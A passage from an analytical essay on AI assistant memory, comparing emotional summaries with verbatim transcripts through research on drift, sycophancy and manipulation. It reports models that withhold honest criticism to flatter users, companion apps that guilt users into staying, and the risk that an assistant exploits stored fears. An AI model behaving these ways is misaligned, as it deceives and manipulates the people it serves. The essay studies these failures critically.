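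The user's background had nothing to do with Kevin, so the test measured whether models could ignore an irrelevant memory. Most of the reasoning models tested used the profile anyway, which often made their answers worse. The result doesn't show that a profile makes a model worse at understanding the user's own feelings. Li and colleagues came closer to testing that when they told models the age, gender and race of each post's author. Accuracy improved only slightly, and the typical score stayed the same.

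An emotional summary might have a larger effect than a job title, because it is about feelings and often about the person under discussion, but neither study tested this. The models in *The Personalization Trap* are older than those in today's assistants, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost far more accuracy than its predecessor, so newer models aren't necessarily better at ignoring a profile. Training may help. After the researchers trained Google's small Gemma 2 2B model on 500 examples of ignoring irrelevant profiles, its score when given profiles rose from 53.3% to 63.7%, but it became somewhat worse at following instructions.

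### The case for remembering feelings

The best argument for emotional summaries is that a message often makes sense only in light of earlier feelings. Suppose that in May Maya writes, "My sister says she'll bring the cake, so we'll see." Without any history, an assistant could take this as a simple remark about cake, but if it knows about the forgotten birthday, it can tell that Maya doubts the cake will arrive and might tactfully suggest a backup. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, in which a user feels overwhelmed by her sister's engagement because of her own earlier breakup.

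A short note can give the model that background, so the user doesn't have to explain something painful again. The full transcript also contains it, but it may be among hundreds of unrelated messages.

*A-MBER* tests this ability with dialogues that span many sessions between a student and a teacher or counsellor. A model has to interpret what the student feels at a particular moment. The second column of scores covers questions where the feeling is only implied and depends on events from much earlier.

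| What the model received | All judgement questions | Implied feelings with a long history |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no history | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| A long stretch of the transcript | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Retrieved passages | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Structured memory | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| The relevant original passages | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Conversation history clearly helped, and structured memory did better than either a long transcript or a search of past conversations. This is the strongest result in favour of organised notes about a person. However, the memory system and the test appear to come from the same team, and the comparison doesn't test the system's emotional notes separately. A model also wrote the dialogues from a plan of the student's emotions, so the answers depend on that script and couldn't be checked with the student.

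The best scores came from giving the model exactly the right passages from the conversation. No real system can select passages that reliably, but the result suggests that structured memory's advantage came largely from better selection. Even with those passages, models scored only 0.68 on questions where the evidence was too weak to show what the student felt. They often gave an answer instead of reporting that the feeling was unclear.

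*ES-MemEval* tests how well models can give emotional support using users' exact words, without emotional notes. It contains conversations with 18 invented users seeking emotional support, with an average of 22 sessions per user over about 15 months. Chen and colleagues had models reply with no history, the full transcript, or four complete sessions retrieved by search. GPT-4o rated the replies for emotional support from 1 to 5.

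| Replying model | No history | Full transcript | Retrieved sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.79 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.53 | 4.32 | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.32 | 4.68 | 4.68 |

GPT-4o judged the replies generously, especially its own, and also played the user. A stricter measure compared the replies with a list of facts about the user's experiences and state of mind. On that measure, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.29 with no history to 0.36 with the transcript and 0.45 with retrieved sessions. Remembering the user clearly improved support, and the original conversations were enough for this. *ES-MemEval* didn't test emotional summaries, which might have done better or worse.

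Mistral also answered questions about the users better when it received whole sessions rather than isolated messages, scoring 1.27 out of 2 compared with 1.15. For Maya, the assistant would retrieve her complaint together with her request for help and her reaction to the draft. But on questions that the history couldn't answer, GPT-4o's score fell from 1.67 to 1.30 when it received retrieved sessions, perhaps because related material made it overconfident.

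### ZifaMem's emotional notes against the transcript

ZifaMem's notes clearly beat the full transcript but not a search of the original text. The study used real conversations between people and AI models, and a model from DeepSeek rated whether each reply recognised and engaged with the emotional context. The table gives the improvement over the full transcript for Claude Sonnet 4.6, in points on the five-point scale, and shows why the result is so hard to interpret.

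| Memory | Improvement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ZifaMem's emotion-tagged notes | 0.64 | 0.27 to 1.00 |
| Retrieved chunks of conversation | 0.51 | 0.10 to 0.93 |
| Mem0's extracted facts | 0.83 | 0.40 to 1.29 |

All three are reliably better than sending everything, and their intervals overlap heavily. Mem0's extracted facts did not do clearly worse than ZifaMem's notes, which suggests that tagging memories with emotions was not the main benefit. The simplest explanation is that Claude replied better when it had less text to read, whatever form that text took.

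The benefit also depended on the model. It was clear for Claude and Qwen3.6, but smaller and possibly due to chance for two other Chinese models. In separate tests, the notes made little or no detectable difference for Gemini, which already scored about 4.06 with the full transcript. The notes may therefore matter less as models get better at using long transcripts.

Fang and colleagues also tried adding an emotion label and its intensity to the prompt. When the model already had ZifaMem's notes, the label made no detectable difference on any of five measures. When the model had the full transcript, the label slightly improved some of Claude's scores but lowered Gemini's score for emotional intelligence by 0.35. The label described the companion's own simulated mood, so it isn't the same as a note about Maya, but the results do show that adding an emotion word doesn't reliably make replies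 more sensitive.

The larger problem is that the DeepSeek model rated the replies, and nobody asked the users what they had felt. A warm reply about Maya's "deep resentment" might well score highly, even though Maya would find it baffling. An assistant can sound more understanding without understanding her any better, and it may also become more inclined to agree with her.

ZifaMem's notes were also weak on timing. In a separate test with histories of about 104,000 tokens, they scored 0.69 points out of 5 lower than the most recent part of the transcript on questions about when things had happened. The sample was small, but the weakness matters because notes about feelings need dates more than notes about most facts do.

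### Using emotion to find the message

A system can also use emotion to search for memories without presenting that emotion to the model as a fact about the user. *ETAMem* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks conversations into short statements and files them by date. It also files neutral statements by event, and positive or negative ones by the feeling or attitude they express. A search can use all three indexes.

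With the model Qwen3-30B, searching by event and date gave 77.9% correct answers on LoCoMo and 74.8% on LongMemEval. Adding the emotion index raised these to 80.8% and 80.4%. Searching by emotion alone gave only 56.2% and 37.4%, partly because that index left out every neutral statement. Most of the questions were about facts and preferences, and the emotion index also held likes and dislikes, such as a user's current favourite barbecue sauce, so the improvement doesn't show that the system understood anyone's feelings.

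ETAMem still went back to the text of the original conversation when the statements it retrieved weren't enough to answer a question. When Qian and colleagues turned this feature off in tests with GPT-4o mini, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 74.2% on LongMemEval but hardly changed on LoCoMo.

Such a system might label Maya's message as negative and use that label to find it when she plans the dinner. If the label is wrong, the search may miss the message or bring it up at an odd moment. But as long as the assistant receives the original message without the label, it can still read her exact words, including the "lol".

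## What happens when a summary is rewritten many times?

Some memory systems, such as ChatGPT's dreaming, repeatedly rewrite their notes. If the model works from the previous note instead of the original messages, it can't restore anything that note left out, and it can't tell guesses in the note from things the user typed. It may then treat a guess as evidence when it writes the next version, so the note can drift away from what the user said.

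Each rewrite can look reasonable next to the one before. The table gives an invented history of Maya's note.

| Version | Note | What the rewrite changed |
|---|---|---|
| First note | "On 12 March, user wrote, half joking, that she was 'so done' with her sister, who had forgotten their mother's birthday again." | |
| First rewrite | "User was 'so done' with her sister for forgetting their mother's birthday again." | Dropped the date and the joke |
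| Second rewrite | "User is frustrated with her sister, who forgets family birthdays." | Turned one evening into the present and one person's birthday into the whole family's |
| Third rewrite | "User has a strained relationship with her sister, which affects family events." | Took a question about a dinner as a sign of tension |
| Fourth rewrite | "User harbours deep resentment toward her sister." | Turned strain between two people into a trait of Maya's |

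Before the third rewrite, Maya asked where to seat everyone at the family dinner. A model that has just read "frustrated with her sister" could easily connect this ordinary question to that frustration. The note would then seem to be based on two conversations, although Maya complained in only one.

Small losses add up. Suppose that a qualifier such as "half joking" has a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite. Its chance of surviving twenty rewrites is

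0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If each rewrite of a note has a 95% chance of keeping a given qualifier, the qualifier has about a 36% chance of surviving 20 rewrites. A system that rewrote the note every night would reach that point in under three weeks. If the note had three qualifiers, each with the same independent chance, all three would survive only about 5% of the time. Even at 99% per rewrite, a single qualifier would have about a 40% chance of surviving 90 nightly rewrites, or about three months.

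The formula assumes that a lost qualifier never comes back. Rereading Maya's original message would restore it, but only if the system has kept that message. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found that whether a model could recover from a drifted memory depended on what the memory had kept, not on how capable the model was.

### Plans that turn into facts

*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) measured drift in facts about people in test conversations as models extracted them into memories and then consolidated those memories over several rounds. It tracked errors in timing (when something happened) and status (whether it was planned, uncertain or real).

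| Model and error | At extraction | By round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, timing | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma, status | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen, timing | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen, status | 12.0% | 92.6% |

These figures don't prove that rewriting alone caused the errors, because the set of memories and the settings for writing them also varied between rounds. But the increase is very large, and the errors affect the same details that Maya's note lost: when she was annoyed and how seriously she meant it.

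A single write can cause such an error. In one test conversation, a woman called Sharon Brown hoped to set up a sports academy, but the resulting memory described her as "actively building" it. When Liu and Zhao gave models distorted memories instead of correct ones, failure rates on the affected questions rose by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Puzzles that GPT-5.4 could no longer solve

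*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on repeated rewriting. The memories in these experiments were task lessons, meaning advice that a model writes for itself after working on a problem, and contained nothing about anyone's feelings. Task lessons have the advantage that researchers can check whether they help.

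Many of the experiments used puzzles in which a model sees pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The researchers chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory, gave it the correct solutions, and had it write lessons from them. In the one-pass condition, it used all the solutions in a single update. In the streaming condition, it revised its lessons after each puzzle.

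After ten rounds of streaming, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19 puzzles, or 52.6%, even though its lessons came from the right answers to those same puzzles. With one-pass lessons, it still solved nearly all of them. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but that is close to the share that GPT-5.4 still solved.)

The starting score of 100% probably exaggerates the fall, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model got right, and it may have solved some of them by luck. When they repeated the experiment ten times, the model averaged 70.0% with one-pass lessons and 55.8% with streamed lessons. They then used a larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory.

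| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

With lessons from ten rounds of rewriting, the model failed 13 of the 33 puzzles ten times in a row. A model that solves a puzzle half the time has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing it that many times in a row. So the lessons seem to have misled the model every time on some puzzles, rather than just making it less reliable.

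Zhang and colleagues also tested newer models as agents that could inspect, revise or delete anything in their own memory. The table shows the models' accuracy on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then got worse. Some decline from the best score is expected, because it is the highest of several noisy scores, and GPT-5.5 had improved by only one puzzle. But only Claude Sonnet 5 ended up doing better with its memory than without one. Longer prompts don't seem to explain the damage, since padding them with other puzzles to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points.

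### Is it safer to add notes than to edit them?

As a control, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the raw episodes (past puzzles with their solutions) instead of lessons. It solved 76.6% of new puzzles, compared with 38.6% without memory, and its accuracy didn't decline as the episodes accumulated. They also limited how the model could change its lessons after each puzzle, to find out which part of the rewriting caused the damage.

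| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Edit existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep raw episodes and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The difference between the first two rows could be chance, but the overall pattern is clear. Deleting whole lessons helped, while editing them did harm. The model also wrote worse lessons when it could see old ones, much as "frustrated with her sister" affected how it read Maya's question about seating. Even the best set of lessons did worse than the raw episodes, apparently because the model lost information the first time it summarised each puzzle.

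Less frequent rewriting did less damage. When the model waited for 32 puzzles before each update, accuracy with ordinary rewriting reached 59.0%. Making the model more sceptical of the lessons also helped. A prompt found by automatic search, which told the model to treat a lesson as "a tentative hint", raised accuracy with damaged lessons from 47.9% to 66.3%.

Applying these results to emotional notes is an inference, and rewriting could damage them more or less than it damages puzzle lessons. A bad puzzle lesson eventually produces a wrong answer that a program can detect, but no similar check would catch a bad note about Maya, so the error might last longer. However, a puzzle lesson has to be exact to be useful, while an assistant can plan a good dinner with only a vague idea of how the sisters get on.

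### Losing a memory in one step

Rewriting can also destroy a memory suddenly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call this context collapse. They studied a system that rewrote all its task lessons at every step while working in AppWorld, a test in which a model operates simulated apps. At step 60, the lessons were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the lessons to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored with no lessons.

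This was a single case. To prevent the problem, they propose storing lessons as separate items and updating only the relevant ones, with ordinary software merging the changes. This does not fully solve it. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, accuracy after 400 steps was 50 points below its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points below with Claude Sonnet 5.

A length limit can remove a fact just because it comes near the end of the summary. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a summary that included a user's favourite skincare brand. The brand was 40% of the way through the summary at session 8 and 93% of the way through at session 30. The summary then outgrew its word limit, the system cut off the end, and by session 35 the brand was gone. At session 50, the only line about skincare concerned the user's niece.

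When rewriting drops a detail, the assistant may not notice that it is missing. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers put 20 unusual project requirements into a conversation, such as using an older version of a programming language, and then had a model summarise its own summaries. When a requirement disappeared, the model made the usual choice without mentioning a gap. If Maya's note loses "half joking", an assistant will probably take her complaint at face value, since that is the usual way to read one.

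### Do feelings fade or grow stronger?

In the example I invented, Maya's note becomes more intense as the model rewrites it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) also illustrates this pattern with an example rather than a measurement, in which a mild preference becomes a strong one. But experiments that track emotion along a chain of models mostly find that the emotion weakens.

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) adapted Bartlett's serial reproduction for language models. Each chain had 100 steps, and at each step Gemini 3.0 Flash received only the previous text and an instruction to pass on the important parts. A 195-word news article kept about a third of its 26 tracked details. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps, so the 0.95 formula is too simple in assuming a constant rate. Hedges had a half-life of about one step, while the name of the city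 always survived. If a user's memories followed the same pattern, "sister" would last much longer than "half joking".

The chains also made texts more alike in how certain they sounded. Ten versions of a passage started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, and all finished near 4.4. Tentative claims became firmer and overconfident ones more cautious, so a long chain might well soften "deep resentment" to "some tension".

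To test whether emotion survives rewriting, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a post about changing jobs, each with a different main feeling. The table shows how often a model judged that the original feeling was still the main one after 100 rewrites, and after one more rewrite for a human reader.

| Original feeling | After 100 steps | After rewriting for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
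| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anger and anxiety persisted through repeated rewriting but often turned into hope when the model wrote for a person. In separate chains of rewrites that varied only the strength of feeling, the most excited post fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale. If memory systems behave similarly, the summary Maya sees could be more cheerful than the notes the assistant uses, so she would have less reason to object to it.

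A single revision by a model can instead make writing more emotional. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that when models revised essays, they increased negative emotional language by 24% to 38% and positive language by 37% to 54%. People's own revisions typically changed each emotion by less than 5%.

The instructions also affect how much a text changes. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with older models. When the models had to rephrase texts without changing the meaning, the texts stayed about as positive or negative as they were at the start. They shifted more when the models had to continue them or take inspiration from them. Asking a model to write down what matters about Maya leaves it more freedom than asking it to rephrase her message.

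There is better evidence that rewriting turns events into generalisations than that it makes summaries more intense. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when models rewrote personal stories, they shifted from describing particular events towards reflecting on them more abstractly. Changing "was annoyed that evening" to "has a strained relationship" is this kind of shift.

Unlike an assistant's memory, these chains received no new messages between steps, and none consisted of notes about a user. A note that has stopped changing may also still be wrong. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that text can settle into a cycle when models repeatedly reword it, and a mistaken note could do the same.

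### Exact words can go out of date

Verbatim records don't drift, but they do become outdated. If Maya types "I hate my job" in March and "best job I've had" in June, both messages stay unchanged, and whoever reads them has to work out how they fit together. She may have changed jobs or got a better manager, or she may just have had a bad week in March. She could also have been joking in June.

When a user's new message conflicts with an earlier one, a system that rewrites its notes can immediately replace "hates her job" with "loves her job", so later models get a short, current answer. With feelings, though, the system can only infer whether the old one has ended, and it might combine the two into "has mixed feelings about work", which may never have been true.

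Leaving the conflict in the record is also risky, because models often miss it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In one example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. Chao and colleagues asked models whether the user still cycled to work, then asked for a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day" and a commuting plan for the week. The best model tested handled only 55.2% of such questions correctly.

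Searching by similarity can make this worse, because a question about commuting resembles the old message about cycling more than the new one about a broken leg. Chao and colleagues therefore favour revising the stored description of the user when new information arrives, which is probably the best argument for rewriting. But *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes replies that still rely on the old situation after the memory has changed. A repair step raised the score on the same test from 0.686 to 0.736 but made no difference on a harder set of questions.

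A summary can also keep a long history from making a model less accurate. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), accuracy on reasoning questions fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20 when models kept the whole dialogue in context. In dialogues where the questions stayed easy, a verified summary of the current state kept accuracy above 80%. The summary had to be correct, though, and only Maya could verify a summary of how she feels about her job.

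If the messages are dated, the assistant can reconcile them when Maya asks for something. It would search for everything she has written about work, not just the closest match, and sort the results by date. It would then look for an event between March and June that explains the change, such as a job offer. If it found none, it could quote both messages with their dates and ask her what had changed. The assistant has to repeat these steps for every relevant request, and it will get the answer wrong if the search misses the June message. The system could reduce that risk by adding a dated note, such as "started a new job in May", without editing either message.

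A new address replaces an old one, but a record of an old feeling stays true after the feeling changes. Maya wrote "I hate my job" in March, and she will need that message if her former employer offers her the job back in December.

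## Which format makes flattery and manipulation easier?

An accurate, up-to-date note about Maya can still lead the assistant to treat her badly. The assistant may flatter her by agreeing that her sister is thoughtless because Maya seems to want to hear it. The company that runs the assistant may exploit what it knows about her, for instance to keep her paying for a subscription. An outsider may also plant a false entry in her memory profile. The clearest comparisons between formats concern flattery, and most of them used notes about opinions or personality.

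### Advice for 38 students

Jain, Park and colleagues (*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 2026) gave 38 American college students a chatbot to use for two weeks in place of their usual assistants. Each student sent it an average of 90 messages. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts. In one, a traveller went to a hotel while a friend without a visa spent 17 hours in a noisy airport. Each question ended with some version of "Was I wrong?", and a Reddit forum had judged the person asking to be wrong in every case. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't at least hint that the person was wrong.

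The models answered with no background, with a student's raw conversations, or with a memory profile of up to 20 sentences about the student's personality. The table shows how often they were sycophantic with no background and how many percentage points that rate changed with each kind of memory.

| Model | No background | Raw conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
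| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations behind it. Gemini's rate went from 30% to about 75%. Llama 4 Scout was the exception, and Jain and colleagues suggest this may be because it writes poor profiles. It also produced nonsense when given some students' conversations, so the researchers had to leave out 38% of them.

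These profiles described personality, so they resemble "harbours deep resentment" more than "is vegetarian". But the profile also came with an instruction to answer in line with the user's personality, which the raw conversations lacked. Jain and colleagues think the instruction may have mattered more than the information. Two other results fit that explanation. Models weren't significantly more sycophantic towards students whose personalities they understood better. And long conversations that had nothing to do with the student raised Gemini's rate by 9 points, nearly as much as the student's own conversations did.

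In a real assistant, the profile and the instruction probably appear together, because a model needs some guidance on how to use the profile. Which of them causes the flattery matters little to Maya but a lot to a designer, because changing an instruction is much easier than changing what the system stores.

### The correction that the note leaves out

Notes can also cause flattery by recording only the user's side of a conversation. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called MIST. Models wrote short conversations in which a user defends a mistaken belief and an assistant politely corrects it. Another model then answered a question that the belief would lead it to get wrong. The researchers counted how often it switched from a correct answer, given without any history, to the answer that fitted the user's mistake.

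The table gives the results for GPT-5.2. MemOS and Zep, like Mem0, are commercial systems that store extracted facts. In these tests, many of those facts were statements of what the user believed.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat history | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Zep's notes | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| MemOS's notes | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Mem0's notes | 3.5% | 41.2% |

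The effect was small for science questions, where a model can rely on its training, and very large for moral questions. Other models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the user's moral error 1.6% of the time when given the chat history and 40.2% of the time when given Mem0's notes.

In one of the conversations, for example, a user argued that going to a work seminar with a cold shows dedication, and the assistant warned about spreading the illness and burning out. Mem0's note included the user's argument but left out the warning. The model switched to the wrong answer when given this note, but kept the right one when given a summary of both sides.

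Bensal and colleagues also varied how the assistant behaved in the original conversation. With the full history, GPT-5.2 adopted the user's moral error 15.5% of the time if the earlier assistant had agreed with the user and 5.3% if it had argued back. With Mem0's notes, the rates were 43.7% and 42.1%, so arguing back made almost no difference. But if the user conceded the point, the rate with Mem0's notes fell to 6.9%. Mem0 recorded the user's change of mind but lost most of what the assistant had said.

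Compression alone does not seem to explain the problem. When the researchers replaced Mem0's notes with prose summaries of the whole conversation, about a fifth of its length, GPT-5.2's rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. Making the summaries longer or shorter had no consistent effect. The summaries also did slightly better than Mem0's notes on a test of factual recall. However, the model was still about twice as likely to adopt the user's error with the summaries as with the full history, and the researchers had no method for updating the summaries as conversations accumulated.

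Some of the errors came from how the system presented the text. GPT-5.2 adopted the moral error 12.6% of the time when it received the transcript as a block of text with a minimal prompt, and 21.4% of the time when it received the same transcript in the prompt normally used for memories. Extracted notes led to errors 31.2% of the time with the memory prompt, but 20.0% with the prompt used for chat history. A verbatim record can therefore lose much of its advantage if the assistant receives it as a set of facts about the user.

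Models wrote both sides of these conversations, and the simulated users were unusually stubborn. In a sample of 50 moral conversations, most raters found 38 at least partly realistic. The notes concerned opinions about right and wrong, so we can only guess how far the result extends to feelings. But Maya's complaint does contain a judgement of her sister. Suppose the assistant had replied in March that some people are just hopeless with dates. A note such as "feels that her sister doesn't care about the family" would leave out this defence of her sister, so in May the assistant would have only Maya's side of the story.

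### One sentence about the user's mood

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of an affective summary, adding a single sentence about the user's mood. They took 200 posts from the same Reddit forum and asked seven models to judge the narrator as a stranger, then presented the same posts as the user's own. In the second case, the models withheld between 28% and 46% of their critical verdicts.

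The researchers next told the models how the user had been feeling lately. In one version, they put this in the system's background instructions, where an assistant might place a stored note. In another, the user mentioned it in an earlier message. Neither version connected the feeling to the events in the post.

With the background note, models withheld even more criticism, and the share of verdicts they dropped rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points for a lonely user, 10.3 for a distressed one and 7.8 even for a joyful one. In a separate set of posts about unpopular opinions, the models seldom switched from disagreeing to agreeing. More often they stopped taking a position and talked about something safer, which a user could easily mistake for balance.

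One post came from a juror who recognised the defendant as a bully from college, hid this from the court and pushed for a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when it judged the poster as a stranger. After reading that the user had been sad lately, it instead replied that having feelings about the outcome was natural.

Being gentle with a lonely person is often right, and Li and colleagues tried to allow for that by measuring the model's verdict separately from its tone. An assistant can kindly tell Maya that she was unfair to her sister, but the models tended to be kind and leave out the criticism.

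The results show no general advantage for exact words, since most models reacted similarly to the background note and the user's own message. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, reacted significantly more to the user's words. Its rate of withheld criticism rose by 16 points when the user mentioned distress directly. A stored message in which Maya writes that she is lonely could therefore soften Claude's advice more than a note recording that she is lonely.

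But the two formats may differ in how often the model sees the user's feeling. If Maya's memory profile includes "has been feeling lonely", the assistant receives it whenever she asks for advice, even in August, after she has made new friends. A search of her old messages would return her message about the lonely evening only if her request resembled it. Li and colleagues gave every model the information every time, so they didn't test this difference.

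### Transcripts can also encourage agreement

Other experiments found much less protection from the full transcript than MIST did. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models factual questions after long dialogues that contained an irrelevant memory that could sway the answer, such as a user's fondness for a city that isn't the capital. The table shows how often the memory swayed the models' answers.

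| What the model received | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 27.4% | 18.7% |
| Full dialogue | 44.7% | 32.7% |
| Best of seven memory systems | 44.5% | 32.0% |
| Worst of seven memory systems | 64.7% | 42.7% |

The full dialogue did about as well as the best memory system and clearly better than the worst, but it still made both models more sycophantic than having no memory. Perhaps the transcript did better in MIST because it contained a correction. When the assistant in MIST had agreed with the user, GPT-5.2 made more errors even with the full transcript. If Maya's old conversations consist of complaints and sympathetic replies, even a word-for-word record of them will contain no disagreement.

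Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, got mixed results when they tested whether models took the user's side in moral and social dilemmas. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance to flattery, GPT-4o mini scored 83 with no memory, 43 with a plain search of past dialogue, and between 44 and 51 with three systems that write notes. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with plain search (67) than with the notes (56 to 63). Both models did much worse with any kind of memory than with none.

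The most alarming figures come from short stored notes. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 cases in which a note about the user's beliefs or identity could distort a neutral answer. The typical model failed in about 97% of them, and GPT-5.2 did best, failing in 59%. The researchers had searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as failed if any of three attempts went wrong, so these rates don't describe everyday use. Failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the notes, so the notes did contribute, but the study didn't test transcripts.

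Showing the model fewer notes can reduce sycophancy, but it can also make the model miss helpful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only notes that closely matched the question, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Telling the model to be careful involves a similar trade-off. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests, a warning to use memory only when appropriate made DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 32 points more accurate when the full dialogue conflicted with the evidence. The same warning made personalised answers 13 to 21 points worse across the systems tested.

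A designer who wants the assistant to give Maya honest advice should probably worry most about personality profiles and about notes that record only her side of a conversation. A summary that includes what the assistant said looks much safer than either. A verbatim record is safer still if it contains some disagreement and the system presents it as a past conversation.

### A ready list of fears and longings

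Flattery can happen without anyone intending it, whereas exploitation means that the company running the assistant, or someone who pays that company, uses information about Maya for its own benefit and against her interests. Suppose her profile contains "afraid of losing touch with her family" and "wants someone to notice how much she does". A companion app could remind her, just as she is about to cancel, that it has never forgotten a birthday. An advertiser could wait for the next quarrel and then offer her a weekend away.

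An emotional profile makes flattery and manipulation easier because the user's words have already been interpreted. Ordinary software can search a million profiles for the word "lonely" and send the matching users an offer, and a few lines about Maya's fears fit easily into any prompt. In a transcript, the same fear may appear only as a joke in March and a question about seating plans in May, so a person or model would first have to infer it.

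It is still unclear how much personal information improves persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly personalised the model's arguments. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes similarly mixed results in the wider research. GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, but large studies found that personalising messages adds little to a strong general prompt.

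*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a much larger effect from a debate experiment, in which personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. The description in *Sensed but Not Told* suggests that the comparison was with human debaters. If so, the figure reflects both the personal details and any advantage GPT-4 already had over people.

These experiments mostly used demographic details and opinions. For example, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gave models a score for each participant's initial attitude and the participant's written explanation of it. The score is a kind of summary and the explanation is in the participant's exact words, but neither is an emotional profile. Such a profile might make a model more persuasive than someone's age and politics do, or it might add just as little.

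Notes about a user's emotions are also more useful to a manipulator when they are accurate. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, appeals personalised with false information did worse than generic ones in both experiments. An app that tried to exploit Maya's "deep resentment" might only puzzle her, since she was mostly rolling her eyes. An inaccurate note could therefore protect her from manipulation, but that isn't a good reason to design a memory system that writes inaccurate notes.

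Companion apps can pressure users even without a long history of conversations with them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes tests in which a language model played the user and said goodbye to apps such as Replika and Character.ai. The researchers identified six kinds of manipulation in the replies, including implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot and pressing the user with questions. For Replika, they created a new profile for every conversation, so the app had no long history to use. The tests therefore don't measure how much worse the manipulation would be if an app had months of notes on what makes a particular user stay.

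### Can the company just write the list later?

A company that keeps transcripts can have a model write an emotional profile from them whenever it wants. A study of 38 students by Jain and colleagues supports this. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini described each student's personality in up to 100 words, using only the raw conversations from two weeks with a chatbot. The students mostly rated these descriptions as somewhat or very accurate, even though many of them had used the chatbot for coursework and practical questions. The models were less successful with political views and more often declined to guess, probably because the conversations revealed less about politics.

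Cost is a weak obstacle to reading full transcripts. The students' conversations averaged about 34,400 tokens, so reading the same amount for a million users would take about 34 billion tokens. A company that already handles a million people's chats could probably afford to read them once more. The transcript contains more detail than the profile, and a model can search it for whatever would be useful in a new campaign.

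So discarding the emotional notes wouldn't protect Maya from a company determined to exploit her, but it would make the exploitation more deliberate, because someone would have to order the analysis, pay for it and perhaps explain it to colleagues or a regulator. With a stored profile, the assistant already has "wants someone to notice how much she does" in its context when it writes to her. If the company trains it to keep users talking, it may learn to use that note without any employee choosing the tactic.

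Keeping only transcripts therefore protects Maya mainly against careless or gradual misuse. Storing less data of every kind would protect her better against a determined operator.

### Telling people what they once felt

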